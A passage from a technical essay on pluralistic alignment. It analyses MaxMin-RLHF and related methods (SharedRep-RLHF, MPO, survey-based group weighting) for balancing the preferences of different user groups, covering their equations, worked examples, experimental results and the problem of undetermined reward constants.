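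Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what happens when several groups supply the labels. Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of them and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p_u$. In the pooled data, $y$ then wins with probability

$$p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u,$$

and a single reward model with enough data learns to reproduce $p$. Chakraborty and colleagues call this implicit averaging.

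The standard method averages the probabilities of choices, which is different from averaging utilities. Suppose a group with 80 per cent of the labels picks answer A over B 70 per cent of the time, while the group with the other 20 per cent picks B 99 per cent of the time. A wins 56.2 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.25 above B. But the majority's own rewards favour A by 0.85 and the minority's favour B by 4.60, so the average weighted by share of labels favours B by 0.24. A minority can't add more than its share of the votes, however strong its preference. This fits the Borda ranking that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) and other work attribute to the standard method.

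*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly, so a single reward model can't rank the answers and may lead to A or C, which leaves half the people with 0. If the developer keeps the groups' labels separate, the minimum rule and Nash welfare both pick B, but the average rule still ties all three at 0.5.

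Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on one reward falls short of the best model for a given group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the labels shrinks and as its preferences move away from everyone else's.

### A reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the method then works as follows:

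1. Assign each user to the reward model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate the expected reward that the current language model gives each group, and find the lowest.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 3.

The objective, their equation 14, is

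$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{u}\; F_{r_u}(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad F_{r_u}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(y,x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer $\pi$ gives to it. The last term penalizes $\pi$ for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training. The penalty measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

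MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over prompts before it takes the minimum, so a group can do very badly on some prompts as long as it does well enough on others. The method also averages within each group, because all of a group's users share one reward model. If the developer sets the number of groups to two when there are really three, the method can merge the third into a larger one.

The minimum has an advantage when the boundaries between groups are arbitrary. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that if a system weights perspectives equally, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence. Splitting a group into two identical halves leaves the minimum unchanged, because each half has the same reward as the whole group.

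### Film reviews and simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A group with 80 per cent of the preference data wanted positive reviews, and a group with 20 per cent wanted short ones. The researchers generated these preferences artificially, using a sentiment classifier for the first group and review length for the second. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

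The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups. GPT-4 simulated the users, 40 to a group. The method sorted 60 training users into two groups and had placed all of them correctly after four rounds.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. In the unequal mixes, group A is the majority.

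| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| One reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

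Group B did best under MaxMin in every pair. With one reward model and a 10:1 mix, the group preferred the original model to the trained one, because the reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly. On the first pair it got only 42 per cent of them right, which is worse than guessing.

The majority group did slightly better without MaxMin in three cases. With a 2:1 mix, its win rate in pair 1 was 57.78 per cent without MaxMin and 57.50 with it, and in pair 2 it was 55.55 without and 54.50 with. With a 6:1 mix, its win rate in pair 3 was 58.06 per cent without MaxMin and 57.78 with it.

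The comparison with the 10:1 mix gives MaxMin an advantage, though, because its reward models were trained on equal numbers of users from the two groups. When the single reward model was also trained on equal numbers, MaxMin's lead for group B was 8 points in the first pair but only 2 and 3 points in the others. With one judgment for each of 50 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

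These experiments also do not include the cases where a pure minimum fails, in which one group is impossible to please or can gain a little only if another loses a lot. A short, positive review satisfies both groups of film readers, and neither group cares much about what the other wants. With Tulu2-7B, all six MaxMin figures are above 50, so one model could improve on the original for both groups.

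### How much data the minimum needs

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and the two groups reached rough parity only when the minority made up about 20 per cent of the population.

The objective gives a small group full priority, but the method estimates that group's preferences only from comparisons made by its members. The reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a tenth of the data has about three times the error. Training then optimizes the language model for an inaccurate estimate of what the group wants.

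Mukherjee and colleagues let the groups share part of the reward model. They used all the data to learn a common set of features, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group puts on each feature. This raised win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 per cent in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue.

Zhong and colleagues use a similar shared structure and prove how quickly the resulting policy approaches the best one. With $M$ groups, $n$ comparisons from each, $d$ features and $r$ shared dimensions, the shortfall is at most proportional to

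$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the data cover the relevant answers well. The same bound holds for the average, Nash welfare and the minimum. They conclude that the choice of rule mainly determines the social goal and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn.

The bound is an upper limit, so the two rules can share it without being equally sensitive to errors. Its last term allows for the largest error among all $M$ groups, and the proof makes that allowance for the average too, even though errors in an average can cancel. The bound is therefore consistent with the earlier calculation for Hibbard's agent, in which errors barely affected the average of 8 billion ratings but pushed the minimum far too low.

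Mukherjee and colleagues find that the extra data their method needs to maximise the minimum grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures the smallest gap between groups. If the gap halves, the method needs 16 times as much extra data.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

More data can't solve a further problem with MaxMin-RLHF. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards. If we add a constant $c_u$ to every reward of group $u$, the difference is

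$$\big(r_u(y) + c_u\big) - \big(r_u(y') + c_u\big) = r_u(y) - r_u(y'),$$

so the new rewards predict every choice exactly as well as the old ones.

Under the average rule this is harmless. The objective becomes

$$\sum_u \eta_u \big(F_{r_u}(\pi) + c_u\big) = \sum_u \eta_u F_{r_u}(\pi) + \sum_u \eta_u c_u,$$

and the last sum is the same for every policy. The penalty for drifting doesn't contain the rewards at all, so the best policy stays the same.

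The minimum rule has no such protection. Suppose group 1's rewards for answers A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, and group 2's are 0, 1 and 2. Leaving the penalty aside, the choices are:

| Constant added | Lowest reward for A | Lowest for B | Lowest for C | Minimum picks | Average picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | B |
| 3 to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C | B |
| 3 to group 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | A | B |

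All three rows fit the same data equally well, yet the minimum rule can pick any of the three answers. Adding a large enough constant to one group's rewards makes the second group the worst-off under every answer, and the model then serves only the second group. Neither the loss that Chakraborty and colleagues use to fit their reward models nor their objective determines these constants, so in practice the constants may depend on details such as the networks' starting weights.

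The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. The constants then affect the minimum only through each group's average over all prompts.

The distinction between levels and units applies here too. Preference comparisons provide differences in reward but not levels, and by the theorem that d'Aspremont presents, a rule with unit comparisons and no level comparisons has to be the sum. MaxMin-RLHF's objective requires level comparisons, which its data don't provide.

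The average is partly affected too, because it measures the size of a difference by how consistently a group chooses. Suppose a group prefers one answer 88 per cent of the time but labels half its comparisons at random. It will appear to prefer that answer only 69 per cent of the time, and the fitted difference in reward will fall from 2 to 0.8. Because of this careless labelling, the average rule would give these people less than half their proper influence.

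Several papers describe part of the problem. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) calls absolute reward values "generally incomparable" across different types of training example. Zhong and colleagues add a positive constant $C_0$ to every reward, note that it cancels from every comparison, and warn that different values of $C_0$ may lead to different best policies. But they use the same constant for every group, which raises every group's expected reward equally and can't change which group is lowest, though it can change which policy is chosen under Nash welfare, which multiplies rewards.

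Their model fixes the groups' relative levels differently, by assuming that each group's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features plus $C_0$. But those levels then depend on the choice of zero point for the features. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to every answer's features leaves all the comparisons the same but changes the reward of a group with weights $\theta_u$ by $\theta_u^\top b$, which can differ from group to group.

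### Where to put the zero

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the problem and a direct repair in *MPO*. If one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for all answers, the best policy will depend largely on that group. To prevent this, researchers normalise each group's rewards, either by subtracting the group's lowest reward or by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

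Choosing any of these repairs means deciding who counts as badly off. Suppose group 1's rewards for three answers are 1.2, 0 and −6, and group 2's are 0, 1 and 0. If we subtract each group's lowest reward, group 1 has 7.2, 6 and 0 and group 2's rewards stay the same, so the second answer has the highest minimum. If we instead subtract each group's highest reward, group 1 has 0, −1.2 and −7.2 and group 2 has −1, 0 and −1, so the first answer has the highest minimum. Under the first method, group 1 looks well off only because it strongly dislikes the third answer, which neither method would choose.

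Wang and colleagues use a different zero:

$$\tilde r_u(x,y) = r_u(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{\,r_u(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

Adding a constant to $r_u$ raises both terms on the right equally, so it has no effect on $\tilde r_u$. Let $\pi_u$ be the model that RLHF would produce for group $u$ alone. It follows from their formula for $\pi_u$ that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_u\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u).$$

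Maximising the minimum therefore means minimising the trained model's largest distance from any group's ideal model. Every group's best possible score is 0, so a group's score shows how far it falls short of its own best. This shortfall could replace a person's rating in the case of the inconsolable person, and it is related to the excess loss in group DRO. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, with guarantees that compare each group's result with the best that group could get from any fixed random mix of answers.

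Wang and colleagues' zero has the same drawback as the shortfall, because the group furthest from its own ideal isn't always the worst-off.

### A group that no answer can please

The penalty for drifting changes what happens when one group gives every answer the same reward. Suppose a model starts out giving answers A and B with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. Group 1 has a reward of 4 for A and 0 for B. Group 2 has a reward of −1 for both. We can calculate how often the trained model would give answer A:

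| Objective | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Group 1's reward alone | 98% |
| Average of the two groups | 88% |
| Minimum, with Wang and colleagues' zero | 83% |
| Minimum, with the rewards as given | 50% |

In the last case the lowest reward is always −1, so only the penalty affects training. The penalty is smallest when the model doesn't change, so the model learns nothing, whereas a constant objective left Hibbard's agent free to do anything.

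Normalising the rewards helps only to a limited extent, because group 2's normalised reward is 0 for both answers. Once group 1's expected reward also reaches 0, raising it further no longer raises the minimum, and the penalty stops the training there. Group 2 therefore keeps the model from improving further for group 1, even though group 2 has no preference between the answers. The average rule has a milder version of this problem, because it gives half its weight to a group with no preference while the penalty keeps its full strength.

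### Tests with conflicting aims

Wang and colleagues compared methods on aims that pull against each other more than short and positive film reviews do. They wanted a model with 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless and humorous. Their own method, MPO, trains a separate model $\pi_k$ for each aim and then multiplies the models' answer probabilities together:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y|x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

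The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and an algorithm sets them to maximise the lowest normalised score. This avoids a further round of reinforcement learning. With a weak penalty, the humorous model got a weight of almost 0, because the harmless model was already humorous enough.

The table compares MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which gives three separately trained models equal weight. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the original model. The figures are win percentages, excluding ties.

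| Penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\beta = 0.1$) | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Strong ($\beta = 0.5$) | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF had the lowest minimum of the three methods in both cases, although it trains directly for the minimum. With the weak penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful, so leaving it unchanged would have given a higher minimum than any of them.

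This doesn't prove that the minimum is a bad objective. The two methods learned from different sources, since MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models and MPO combined models that the researchers had trained on the preference data. A reward model that measures helpfulness badly can also give a high score to an answer that the judges consider poor. And the three aims are qualities of an answer, not the preferences of different groups of people.

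Srewa and colleagues run tests that come closer to real people, using national and demographic groups from opinion surveys. A model predicts how a group's members would divide among the possible answers to a question, and each group's score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the prediction matches its answers. This fixed scale avoids the undetermined constant, because for every group a score of 1 means a perfect match. The groups conflict because one prediction can't match two different distributions of opinion.

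Srewa and colleagues warn that training on the worst group alone discards information the model could learn from the other groups' scores. Their adaptive weighting uses every group's scores and switches to a plain average once they are nearly equal. It usually kept a higher overall score than the minimum rule. A second model, trained on survey answers, predicts each group's opinions and supplies the target, so the survey respondents don't judge the language model directly.

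A model with a good minimum score across groups can still misrepresent the population as a whole. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another would choose option A. A prediction of 50 per cent minimises the larger of the two groups' errors, whatever their sizes. But if the first group makes up nine-tenths of the population, 74 per cent of people overall would choose A. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the welfare of the worst-off group as one worthwhile aim among several, and caution against assuming that it preserves the full range of disagreement.

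None of these experiments trained a model on the reactions of live users who wanted incompatible things, and none included a group that nothing could satisfy.

MaxMin-RLHF has nevertheless been influential in research. Mukherjee and colleagues call it the "de-facto framework" for treating groups with different preferences fairly. No developer is publicly known to have trained a released language model with it.
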